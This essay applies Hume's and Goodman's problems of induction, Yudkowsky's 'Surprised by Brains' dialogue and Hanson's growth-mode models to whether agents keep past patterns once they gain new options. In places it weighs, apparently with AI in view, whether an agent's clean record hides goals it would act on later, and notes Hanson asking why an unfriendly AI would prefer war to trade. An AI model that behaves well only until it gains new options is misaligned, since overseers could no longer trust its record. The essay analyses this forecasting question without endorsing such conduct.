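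Such facts can also make a short record sufficient. Someone who knows how steel behaves under load can watch a bridge carry one heavy lorry and reasonably expect it to carry another tomorrow, while someone who knows nothing about steel might want to watch a thousand lorries cross first.

### Hume's problem

But knowledge of causes also comes from experience. We expect the laws of motion to hold tomorrow because they have always held, and that is the kind of reason we were trying to improve on. David Hume raised this difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in his *Enquiry* (1748).

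Hume asked what argument could justify inferring things we haven't observed from things we have. In Henderson's account of Hume's reasoning, it would have to rest on either pure logic or experience. A logical proof would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory, but it isn't, since anyone can imagine bread that looks as it always has but poisons the eater. An argument from experience would have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what it was supposed to establish. Hume concluded that custom leads us to expect more of the same, and that no argument justifies the habit.

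If Hume is right, people who rely on the human record cannot justify their confidence that the future will be normal, but neither can people who forecast a departure justify theirs. Someone who predicts that people will abandon biological reproduction once they can is relying on past experience of human motives and of how people act on them when obstacles disappear. Without any inference from experience, there is no reason to think change more likely than sameness.

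Russell considered escaping the circle by arguing that every past day was once in the future and resembled the days before it when it came, so perhaps we do have experience of the future. He replied that we have experience only of "past futures", and that the question is whether "future futures" will resemble them. A similar argument about humans is that somebody in each earlier century could have predicted that new inventions would end normal life, and would have been wrong, so perhaps the same prediction is wrong now. Those failures are evidence against a general habit of predicting upheaval, but much weaker evidence against a prediction about a particular option that none of those centuries had.

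People who expect a departure make the same sort of bad argument when they say that we should expect surprise here because forecasters have so often been surprised. Russell would answer with his example of the swans. A man who has seen many swans, all of them white, may reasonably conclude that all swans are probably white. The existence of black swans does not show that he reasoned badly, because improbable things sometimes happen. But he would have been more careful about colour in particular if he had known that it varies a good deal within many animal species.

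A forecaster can use knowledge of that kind about human habits. Marriage customs have varied enormously between societies, while everyone has eaten, so the past is better evidence that people will keep eating than that they will keep any particular marriage custom. That evidence is limited, though, because nobody has yet had the option of living without food.

Hume's problem gives no reason to prefer either side of this dispute, because both must assume that some things about the world stay the same. They disagree about which things. People who trust the record assume that the behaviour will continue, while their critics assume that the motives that produced it will. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman treated the question of which patterns to project into the future as a problem of its own.

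### Goodman's emeralds

Goodman invented the colour word "grue", whose definition depends on a chosen date, such as the start of 2040. An object is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect emeralds mined in 2041 to be green, whereas if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue, and the observations so far fit both predictions perfectly.

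Behavioural records have the same ambiguity. One hypothesis, "stays normal", is that an agent will keep to the ancestral pattern whatever it becomes able to do. Another, "stays normal until the options arrive", is that it keeps to the pattern while it has no alternative and may leave once it has one. Any observation made before the options arrive that fits one hypothesis also fits the other, much as a game-playing agent's training can fit several different goals.

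Someone who trusts the record will object that "stays normal until the options arrive" is contrived to produce a certain result. Nobody takes seriously the idea that emeralds are green only until 2040, and one could just as easily say that people will stay normal until the next total eclipse.

Some would defend "green" as a simple word and reject "grue" as a compound of two colours and a date, but Goodman replied that the length of a definition depends on which words one starts with. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains his argument. Call an object "bleen" if it is blue and someone has examined it before the date, or if it is green and nobody has. An object is then green if it is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would therefore need both words and a date to define "green".

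Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions that came true, but they have no such history with "grue". By this standard, "stays normal until the options arrive" is quite well entrenched. Employers and parents have long distinguished honest people from people who have had nothing to steal, and have used that distinction to make successful predictions.

Another defence appeals to the simplicity of laws. Henderson quotes the philosopher John Foster, who found a law restricted to some particular period "more mysterious, inherently more puzzling" than one that holds at all times. That seems right about emeralds that would be blue from 2040. But an agent can leave a pattern without obeying a law that changes, because it can want the same things throughout and act differently when it gets new options. For example, a dog might steal a roast on the first evening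 its owners leave it indoors without any change in its character.

Mechanism separates the two hypotheses from sillier ones like them more clearly than simplicity does. A calendar date has no effect on the colour of a stone, whereas having an option obviously affects whether an agent takes it. If people had spent their lives in the tropics, their evidence would fit "water is liquid" and "water is liquid until it gets cold enough" equally well. The longer version might look contrived, but it is the true one. Hume wrote of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and thought that the prince reasoned correctly from what he knew. The prince had no experience of cold, and watching warm water for longer would not have made up for that.

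The complaint about gerrymandering has force when nobody says which options matter. Suppose new options arrive, agents decline them, and someone who predicted a departure replies that they meant other options. If they can say this every time, no behaviour could count against their prediction. They have to name the options in advance and estimate how often agents would take them. They should also divide their initial belief in a departure among the options. If they give a departure a 50 percent chance, and think ten options are equally likely to be the one that causes it, they can give only 5 percent to each.

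### Counting opportunities

Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence depends on how likely we were to find the evidence if it existed. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a man who fishes using a net with two-inch holes and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. His catch would look the same even if the sea were full of smaller fish.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that researchers who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they did not much expect to find any. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the conclusion gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. Likelihood ratios can accommodate much of this practice, since even a small chance of finding something makes its absence weak evidence. Brewer's practical advice also applies to a clean behavioural record,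 where the related assumption is that the agents had opportunities to behave otherwise, which an investigator can check.

Suppose we start with 50 percent belief in each hypothesis. A clean record is certain under "stays normal". Under "stays normal until the options arrive", suppose an agent with an opportunity takes it 20 percent of the time. If there have been no opportunities, a clean record is also certain under this hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief in each stays at 50 percent, whether the record covers 10,000 generations or ten million.

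With three opportunities, the probability of a clean record under "stays normal until the options arrive" is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.512, or 1.95, and belief in "stays normal" rises to 1/(1 + 0.512), or 66 percent. That belief rises quickly with further opportunities if the record stays clean.

| Opportunities, all declined | Probability of this if the agent "stays normal until the options arrive" | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "stays normal" |
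|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.512 | 1.95 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.107 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0115 | 87 | 98.9% |
| 50 | 0.000014 | about 70,000 | above 99.99% |

This calculation does not depend on the number of years. Fifty opportunities in one afternoon would raise belief as much as fifty spread over a millennium, and a quarter of a million years without any would leave it unchanged. People may find long records convincing because they often contain more opportunities than short ones, but in that case the evidence comes from the opportunities, so a forecaster should count those rather than the years.

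As with Laplace's generations, a short forecast is safer than a long one. After the agent has declined three opportunities, the chance that it declines the next one is 93 percent, but the chance that it declines all of the next fifty is only 66 percent.

The 20 percent figure is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If agents of the leaving kind took only 1 percent of their opportunities, fifty untaken opportunities would raise belief to just 62 percent, and it would take about 1,100 to match the last row of the table. The starting belief matters less as untaken opportunities accumulate. At the 20 percent rate, someone who began at 10 percent would be at 18 percent after three and close to 99.99 percent after fifty.

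The table also treats each opportunity as an independent test, which repeats Laplace's mistake about the sunrise if the opportunities are all alike. Perhaps there is a 20 percent chance that agents of the leaving kind would take a certain option every time, and an 80 percent chance that they would refuse it every time. Fifty refusals from such agents are then as likely as one, so belief that the agents are not of the leaving kind rises to 56 percent after the first refusal and stays there. Offering the agents fifty different options would be a much better test than offering the same one fifty times.

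Even a varied set of options may leave out the one that matters. A treasurer who has passed up fifty chances to take ten pounds from the petty cash probably doesn't steal small sums. Her refusals are weaker evidence of what she would do with an unguarded account holding ten million, because someone who would steal only a fortune would also have refused the ten pounds.

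## The first language users

Almost every option people have gained since they began to speak depends on language. In *Surprised by Brains*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined someone trying to forecast the effects of language in advance. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the institute where Soares works, wrote the piece during a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might become powerful.

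### The Skeptic and the Believer

The piece is a dialogue between two agents who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence, not even their own. Hominids with language have just appeared, and the agents argue about what these hominids might do. The Believer expects many brains, building on each other's work, to start designing complicated machinery. Until then, only natural selection had produced such machinery, and each new complex adaptation had taken hundreds of thousands of years.

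The Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50 percent faster than natural selection, and calculates that they would take the lead in another eight billion years, unless the Sun swells up first. That figure makes sense if natural selection has a head start of about four billion years, since brains would gain half a year on it every year. The Believer means about a thousand times faster. By the same arithmetic, brains would then catch up in about four million years.

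The Skeptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like this, and that the only new thing about hominids is that they can send "low-bandwidth signals over their vocal cords". The Skeptic argues that all experience so far suggests finding a good complex design takes millions of years, and that the hominids' best product, a hand axe, looks weak compared with a dividing cell.

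The Believer replies that the lack of precedent is the point, and that the hand axes are crude because hominids have only just started. The first molecule that copied itself is a partial precedent, and anyone reasoning like the Skeptic would have given it almost no chance of leading to anything.

If designing machinery requires language, then animals had no opportunity to do it in hundreds of millions of years of having brains, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The Skeptic's record shows that brains alone are not enough to design machinery, but it is not evidence about brains that can talk to each other.

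The Skeptic's objections are stronger when they concern how any of this would work. The Skeptic asks how brains could build anything complicated when they cannot direct ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. The Believer can only say that they will think of a way. The Skeptic then asks how brains could find good designs without the millions of trials that natural selection needs. The Believer answers that brains can use abstraction, which means looking at a few designs and working out what others would be like. The Skeptic asks whether this power comes from a potion or an amulet. The Believer is right about abstraction, since an engineer can reject a weak bridge on paper, but cannot explain how brains do it.

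The Skeptic then argues that chimpanzees should be 95 percent as good as hominids at trading ideas, since they split from hominids only a few million years ago and share 95 percent of the hominid genome. The Believer suggests that learning might compound during childhood, or that one missing part might make a large difference to what a mind can do. When asked why that should be so, the Believer can only guess.

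Even the Believer's forecasts fall far short of what happened. The boldest is that brains a billion years from now will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. Boeing took about three years to get the 747, an aircraft with several million parts, from its first order to its first flight. The Believer also gives a planet-sized brain a 10 percent chance of coming up with a complicated new design within one day, and the Skeptic chokes. A programmer with an ordinary brain can sometimes do this in a day, if a computer program counts as a complex design.

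Another forecast is that hominids could take as little as a million years to get from their first exact and lasting way of storing information to their first machines as complicated as cells. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and factories already make computer chips with more than 100 billion transistors. A chip is simpler than a cell in many ways, but hardly anyone would now expect machines as complicated as cells to take another 995,000 years.

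Yudkowsky wrote both parts knowing what had happened. The Believer's overly cautious estimates illustrate a mistake that a forecaster could make, but they are not evidence that real forecasters usually make it. He could also have written a Believer who expected the hominids to reach the Moon within a century of first using language.

### Capability and goals

The two observers argue about how fast hominids will design things and how complicated their designs will be. Neither asks what the hominids will want, or whether they will keep finding mates and raising children.

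The Skeptic would have done better in a dialogue about family life. Suppose the Skeptic had said that hominids have always raised their young in families and that talking would not stop them, while the Believer predicted that most would soon live in some entirely different way. The Skeptic would have been right about most of them for well over 100,000 years. The Believer could have pointed to exceptions such as monks and nuns, whose vows depend on ideas that nobody could have without language, but they have always been a small minority.

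The example therefore supports one premise of the argument from new options, namely that agents can acquire options that nothing in their predecessors' record would have suggested. It doesn't show what they will do with those options. People can do very new things from old motives, as they did when they eradicated smallpox.

### When people began to speak

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers date it indirectly. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) used genetics in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. Every human population today has full language, and the world's roughly 7,000 languages have similar structures. If the capacity for language had evolved after humans first split into separate populations, some groups should lack it or have something quite different. So the capacity must be at least as old as the first split, which separated the ancestors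 of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else.

Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic estimates of the date of that split. Their limits ranged from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, and the medians put the split at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. This is the latest date by which the capacity for language arose, and it could be much older. The argument also assumes that the capacity did not arise in one population after the split and spread to the others through interbreeding.

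Other researchers prefer different dates. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that something like modern speech is about half a million years old and that Neanderthals had it. Some scholars date language to roughly 50,000 years ago, when fully modern behaviour first appeared in Africa, according to a view quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued against the idea of a sudden change at that time. They found bone tools, long-distance trade, pigments and specialised hunting in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time, and concluded that people had assembled modern behaviour gradually. They blamed the older view on a bias towards European sites. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, agree that there was no revolution but also doubt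 that modern behaviour accumulated steadily. In their account, innovations came and went in different parts of Africa, and there were long periods when little changed.

Whichever of these dates is right, people who could talk kept hunting and gathering for a very long time. According to the same MIT handout, everyone lived mainly this way until about 11,000 years ago. If language is 135,000 years old, that period covers 92 percent of the time since language began, or nearly 5,000 generations. The share is 98 percent if language is 500,000 years old, and 78 percent if it is only 50,000 years old.

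Language was a huge gain in ability, yet daily life stayed much the same for thousands of generations, and someone who trusts the record could fairly cite this. But farming also requires suitable plants, a suitable climate and a good deal of knowledge. Most of those generations probably had no opportunity to farm, so we can't tell much from their continued hunting about whether they would have farmed given the chance. The case does show that a new general ability can take a very long time to produce the options that change how people live.

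### An observer 100,000 years ago

Suppose a careful observer in Africa 100,000 years ago tried to forecast what people would do next. The observer knew everything that had happened so far and, unlike Yudkowsky's pair, knew what intelligence is.

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. They compared the counts with the range that chimpanzees and inexperienced human toolmakers can manage. Until 1.8 million years ago, tools took one to six steps, which is within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven. The number then rose quickly to between five and eighteen, and Paige and Perreault infer that people had begun to build on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

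The observer could therefore have known that hominids were accumulating knowledge. Whether the process was speeding up is harder to say. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, list 103 innovations of the Old Stone Age, from stone hammers to number symbols, with the date at which each became established. Sorting the list by their periods gives these totals:

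| Years ago | New innovations | Per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 2 million | 11 | 0.8 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Since 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

An observer 100,000 years ago would have seen all but the last two rows. The pace had clearly picked up after 600,000 years ago, but the most recent period then was no faster than the one from 400,000 to 300,000. The observer could not have predicted from the totals that the rate was about to rise more than fourfold. The numbers are small and partly reflect what has survived. Colagè and d'Errico also note that archaeologists have often stressed the first occurrence of an innovation even when it later proved to be isolated.

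The kinds of innovation might have been more informative than their number. By that time people had buried their dead, worn shells as ornaments, engraved abstract patterns and exchanged exotic goods over long distances. They did not yet have bows, eyed needles or pictures of animals. Brains were also getting larger, which the Believer had taken as a sign that more intelligence was still an advantage. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* dates one acceleration in brain growth to about 113,000 years ago.

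Neanderthals showed many of the same signs as modern humans. *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities* describes them fishing, fitting stone points to handles, burying their dead and wearing eagle talons and shells at broadly the same time. Their brains were as large as those of modern humans. An observer relying on these signs would have expected both populations to build cities eventually, but Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago without doing so.

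Unlike archaeologists, the observer could have listened to people talk. Objects are a poor guide to minds, as Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) shows in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*. The study compared the belongings of present-day African foragers, who have full language, and found that the foragers may leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour. The observer could have heard someone explain how to make glue from bark to a listener who had never seen it done. That would be better evidence of their abilities than beads, because it shows how knowledge could spread and accumulate without each person rediscovering it.

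An observer could sensibly have forecast from all this that knowledge would keep building up, perhaps for a very long time, and might one day change how people lived. The observer would have had no good way to predict when that change would come. A prediction that the next generation would hunt and gather would have been right about 3,600 times in a row before it began to fail.

### An example picked in hindsight

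People cite the first language users because an enormous change followed, but most new traits have led to nothing comparable with civilisation. Echolocation in bats, mound-building in termites, electric shocks in eels and colour change in octopuses might have seemed just as remarkable to an observer who had never seen them, yet nobody writes dialogues about their origins.

Observer selection makes this worse, because only a species with language can discuss what language led to. Anyone who has this argument will therefore find at least one break from ancestral patterns in their own past, however rare such breaks are.

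Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he needs only one case. The Skeptic gives the Believer's prediction almost no chance simply because nothing like it has happened before, and a single counterexample shows that this reasoning can fail badly. That is a fair answer to someone who treats a lack of precedent as proof, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how often the reasoning fails.

The forecaster also needs to know which features of a new trait make a break on this scale more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 traits in the history of life looked as new as language did, and that two of them, self-copying and language, led to such a break. An observer who knows only that a trait is new should then give it a 1 in 500 chance of leading to one. Now suppose that four of the 1,000 traits, including these two, let improvements build on one another in a new way. An observer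 who recognises this feature in a trait should raise the chance to 2 in 4, or 50 percent.

Almost all of that increase comes from understanding what the trait does. Newness alone counts for little, as it did with umbrellas.

### Why chimpanzees were left behind

In a comment under the dialogue, Hanson answered the Skeptic's question about chimpanzees better than the Believer had. He argued that species can hardly exchange useful genes, so when early humans developed some key improvement to the brain, chimpanzees could not get it. The improvement could spread only as humans spread.

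Hanson added that innovations among humans also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences in language and culture slow this down, but enough still spreads to limit the lead of the first group with a new idea. He thought the important question about any future innovation was what would stop it from spreading in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered that the important improvements in AI would be changes to the mind itself, and that even if AIs traded such changes with one another, a person could not install a better cortex. Hanson replied that this still did not explain why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs, or why an unfriendly AI would prefer war to trade.

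Chimpanzees fit Hanson's account. They have traditions and some teaching of their own, but according to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, nobody has found them building on earlier inventions beyond tools with three parts. Chimpanzees also show that access to ideas is not the only barrier, because one raised among humans hears many good ideas but can use very few of them.

Hanson's point matters for the behavioural record because it concerns who gets a new option. If the option spreads widely, many people face the same choice, and an observer soon has many opportunities to count. If one group keeps it to itself, the record may contain no opportunities until that group acts.

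### Pope's explanation

Quintin Pope thinks humans broke from ancestral patterns as fast as they did for a reason peculiar to evolution. He assumes that a brain adjusts itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation. Natural selection adjusts the gene pool once in that time. For most of the history of life, nearly everything a brain had learned was lost when the animal died.

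Culture let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning reached the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. At that rate, it would overcome the four-billion-year head start in the Skeptic's race in about 40,000 years. This did not require a sudden improvement in brains. They could have improved steadily for millions of years with little visible effect until people found a way to pass on more of what they learned.

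Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of break from AI, since AI developers do not throw away nearly all the learning they pay for. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who used landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes exploded, but all other carmakers can learn from that is to avoid landmines.

The archaeology fits this account only loosely. If Paige and Perreault are right, people were building on each other's knowledge by 600,000 years ago, yet for the next half a million years only a few new techniques appeared every 100,000 years. That does not look like a process running 100,000 times faster than evolution. Scerri and Will think that human populations needed many millennia to become large and connected enough for knowledge to accumulate reliably.

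Pope could answer that the share of learning that survived was much smaller at first. If it were one part in 100 million, culture would advance only about 12 times as fast as genes. The mechanism would still hold, but most of the explanation would then be whatever raised the share, such as larger populations or better language.

One critic of Pope's post disputed its account of history. Animals have many ways to pass on without genes what they have gained, including teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In some regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same, which seems useful for copying a parent. The critic argued that if passing on more knowledge had been so valuable, animals that already had the means would probably have done it.

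In the critic's alternative account, the decisive event was the start of culture as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas multiply and compete in many brains at once. Through that process, people happened to discover fire, symbols and the division of labour. If so, modern children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge may be a result of thousands of generations of living with culture rather than culture's original cause. Similarly, the friendliness of modern dogs is not evidence that wolves became dogs because they were already unusually friendly.

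Early toolmaking supports part of this. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated African sites and found none large enough to suggest that people ever forgot how to make stone tools. So learned skills seem to have survived across generations for a very long time before anything dramatic happened. A defender of Pope can still say that keeping a skill is different from improving it, and that chimpanzees are much better at keeping skills than at improving them. The disagreement is partly about which step was difficult, and the evidence does not settle it.

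### Whether the human break is evidence about AI

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that evolution and AI training differ but denies that the differences make the human case irrelevant. He says that if we ignored every precedent whose cause we understood and could not find in AI, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. Someone who shares Norton's view of induction may accept this, since on that view a past case is useful only if it shares the relevant facts with the new one.

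Mowshowitz has a stronger argument, based on an imagined history in which civilisation developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. It would be crazy, he writes, not to let that affect our expectations about AI. And if that history would have been reassuring, the actual one must be at least slightly worrying.

Pope's account suggests a reply. He thinks evolution was so wasteful that a break was easy to predict once people could pass on what they learned, whether or not capable learners generally tend to break away suddenly. The break would then be equally probable on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. The steady history that Mowshowitz imagines would have been surprising mainly because it would have refuted Pope's understanding of evolution.

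How close the ratio is to 1 depends on how much we trust Pope's explanation. Suppose a break was certain if the general tendency exists. If it does not exist, suppose a break was still certain if Pope is right about the cause, but had a 20 percent chance if he is wrong. Someone who is 90 percent confident in Pope's explanation should put the probability of a break without the tendency at 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.92, so the ratio is 1/0.92, or about 1.1. For someone who is 30 percent confident, the probability is 0.44 and the ratio is about 2.3. These invented figures show why the dispute over prehistory matters. The less certain we are about why humans changed so fast, the harder it is to dismiss the change as a peculiarity of evolution.

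The two also disagree about how much AI development resembles culture. Pope accepts that AIs might speed up progress by doing AI research or by gathering their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one humans made. Mowshowitz thinks both activities look very much like people working out how to teach each other.

### What changed in people's behaviour

Pope also argues that we should expect ancestral and modern people to behave differently, because they are separate products of similar brains, and each person learns from birth in their own surroundings. Critics often treat humans as agents that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another, but Pope objects that no individual moved from the savannah to the city.

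If this is right, humans are a poor example of a finished agent whose behaviour changes when it meets new situations. But it also weakens the case for expecting people to keep to ancestral patterns. A record of 5,000 generations of hunters is evidence of how people turn out when hunters raise them. For people raised differently, the best guide is behaviour that has reappeared in every kind of society so far, such as sexual desire and attachment to children.

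Mowshowitz is not reassured by the idea that behaviour depends so heavily on the details of training. He also describes how reproduction has constrained culture. A religious order whose members had no children had to recruit entirely from other people's families, which limited how large such groups could become. He thinks this constraint worked much better when culture changed slowly, and that far more people now live in cultures with low birth rates.

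He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Ideas that discourage parenthood tend to die out with the people who hold them when children learn mostly from their parents, but they can spread faster than their holders disappear when children learn mostly from strangers. For nearly all the time since people began to speak, ideas could travel no faster than a person could walk, so most of the human record comes from the conditions in which this check on such ideas was strongest.

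## Farming and industry

Since the last ice age, people have twice changed how they live on a scale that nothing in their past had suggested. Hunters and gatherers gave way to farmers, and in the last few centuries farmers have given way to people who work in factories, shops and offices. These are the best-documented breaks from earlier ways of living, so they are a good test of the claim that the past contains no evidence against normal behaviour continuing.

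### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson measured both breaks using world product, the value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded world product before modern times, but the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it back to one million BC from population figures. He reasoned that most people lived near subsistence, so output grew about as fast as population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with more recent estimates, which gave him 54 points starting at two million BC.

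He assumed that history consists of a few periods, or modes, each with its own fixed doubling time, and fitted a curve by minimising the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Taking logarithms makes a 10 percent error count the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. Otherwise, the fit would have depended almost entirely on the huge figures for recent decades.

The simplest version adds the modes together, and the fastest one eventually dominates however small it starts. This needed four terms to fit well, including one with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson found hard to interpret. He preferred a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual:

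C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is output from the old mode and y is output from the new one. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

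| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The first speed-up compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size every 34 million years. The 6.3-year doubling time is the pace industry would reach after the slow transition ended, but when Hanson wrote, world product was doubling about every 15 years.

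If the next speed-up is the same size as one of these three, the next mode will double output every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven millionfold in a year. Hanson admitted that this sounds fantastic, but argued that accurate forecasts of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. With the plain sum, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years when he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), he wrote that a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A starting point of 6.3 years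 would give roughly a week to a month.

The dates are less certain still. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the preferred model would put the next break in 1976 or 1996. A slightly different assumption about what stays constant gives dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The plain sum forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, and the true figure was 37-fold. The preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry 40 years too late. This is a respectable result, but it tests whether a break already under way will continue, and gives little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted a new one.

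A forecaster in the farming era who knew how much growth had sped up from hunting to farming would have expected output to double every 3.7 years in the next mode, which is not far from industry's actual 6.3 years. But if she had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting had, she would have expected it to dominate until about AD 3200, more than a thousand years longer than it did.

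### A base rate from two events

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Human growth has had two breaks since two million BC, but their base rate depends on the unit a forecaster divides by. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, one participant proposed counting doublings of output and assigning a significant chance of acceleration to each one. In 2008 Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry.

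| Unit | Number so far | Breaks | Chance of a break in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since 2 million BC | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% |
| Centuries since 10,000 BC | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Doublings of output since 2 million BC | 26 | 2 | about 40% |

The last row assumes that output goes on doubling every 15 years, so that a century contains between six and seven doublings. Depending on the unit used, the same two events give either a negligible or a nearly even chance of a break in the next hundred years. There is a case for counting in doublings, since a larger economy contains more people who might find a new way to grow. But any rate estimated from two events is very uncertain. A standard 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which would put the chance in the last row anywhere from 6 to 84 percent.

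In a LessWrong comment collected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected that a similar model rests on "just two particular transitions in all of human history". He saw no reason to assume that they belong to a series. Ege Erdil replied that one can't assume that present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model of how often such transitions occur. Both points seem right to me as arithmetic, since the rate is very uncertain and refusing to estimate it amounts to choosing zero.

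The number of breaks is also open to dispute. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve to the same kind of data. Leaving out random shocks, its core is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's estimate for the period since 10,000 BC is 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. Times that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, with a median of 2047. On this account farming and industry are "gentle undulations" in one long acceleration, and there were no breaks to count.

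Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either leap or collapse. He does not expect infinite output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population figures, and predicted that the number of humans would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

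The single curve also underestimates early industrial growth. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman reported that when he fitted the curve to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but complains that Hanson never specified how random errors arise, which makes it hard to say that one curve fits better than another.

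*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) questions whether exponential modes exist even in recent data. It finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. Productivity is only one part of world output, so these results don't directly refute Hanson, but they show three breaks where he has one industrial break.

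All these curves rest on poor data. Hanson bases his whole hunting era, before 10,000 BC, on two population estimates, one of about ten thousand people and one of about half a million. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and notes that his model requires fairly smooth growth among foragers. Garfinkel expects that period to have been messy, with changes in climate and human biology causing much of the variation. When he tested population figures up to 1700 for acceleration, he could not rule out plain exponential growth, though he put little weight on this result because the data were so weak. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, however, judges De Long's estimates plausible and its own conclusions insensitive to the oldest ones.

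Better data might greatly change the estimated rate, but they are unlikely to show that farming and industry did not sharply change how people lived. A forager who expected all future generations to forage would have been wrong whichever curve is correct.

### The dispute over method

Hanson brought his growth modes into his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky did not think much could be learned about AI from a series of past transitions. He accepted that when a task resembles many earlier ones, as a building project does, people predict its length better from how long those took (the outside view) than by imagining it step by step. But he argued that when the causes change, people only end up quarrelling over which past cases are similar.

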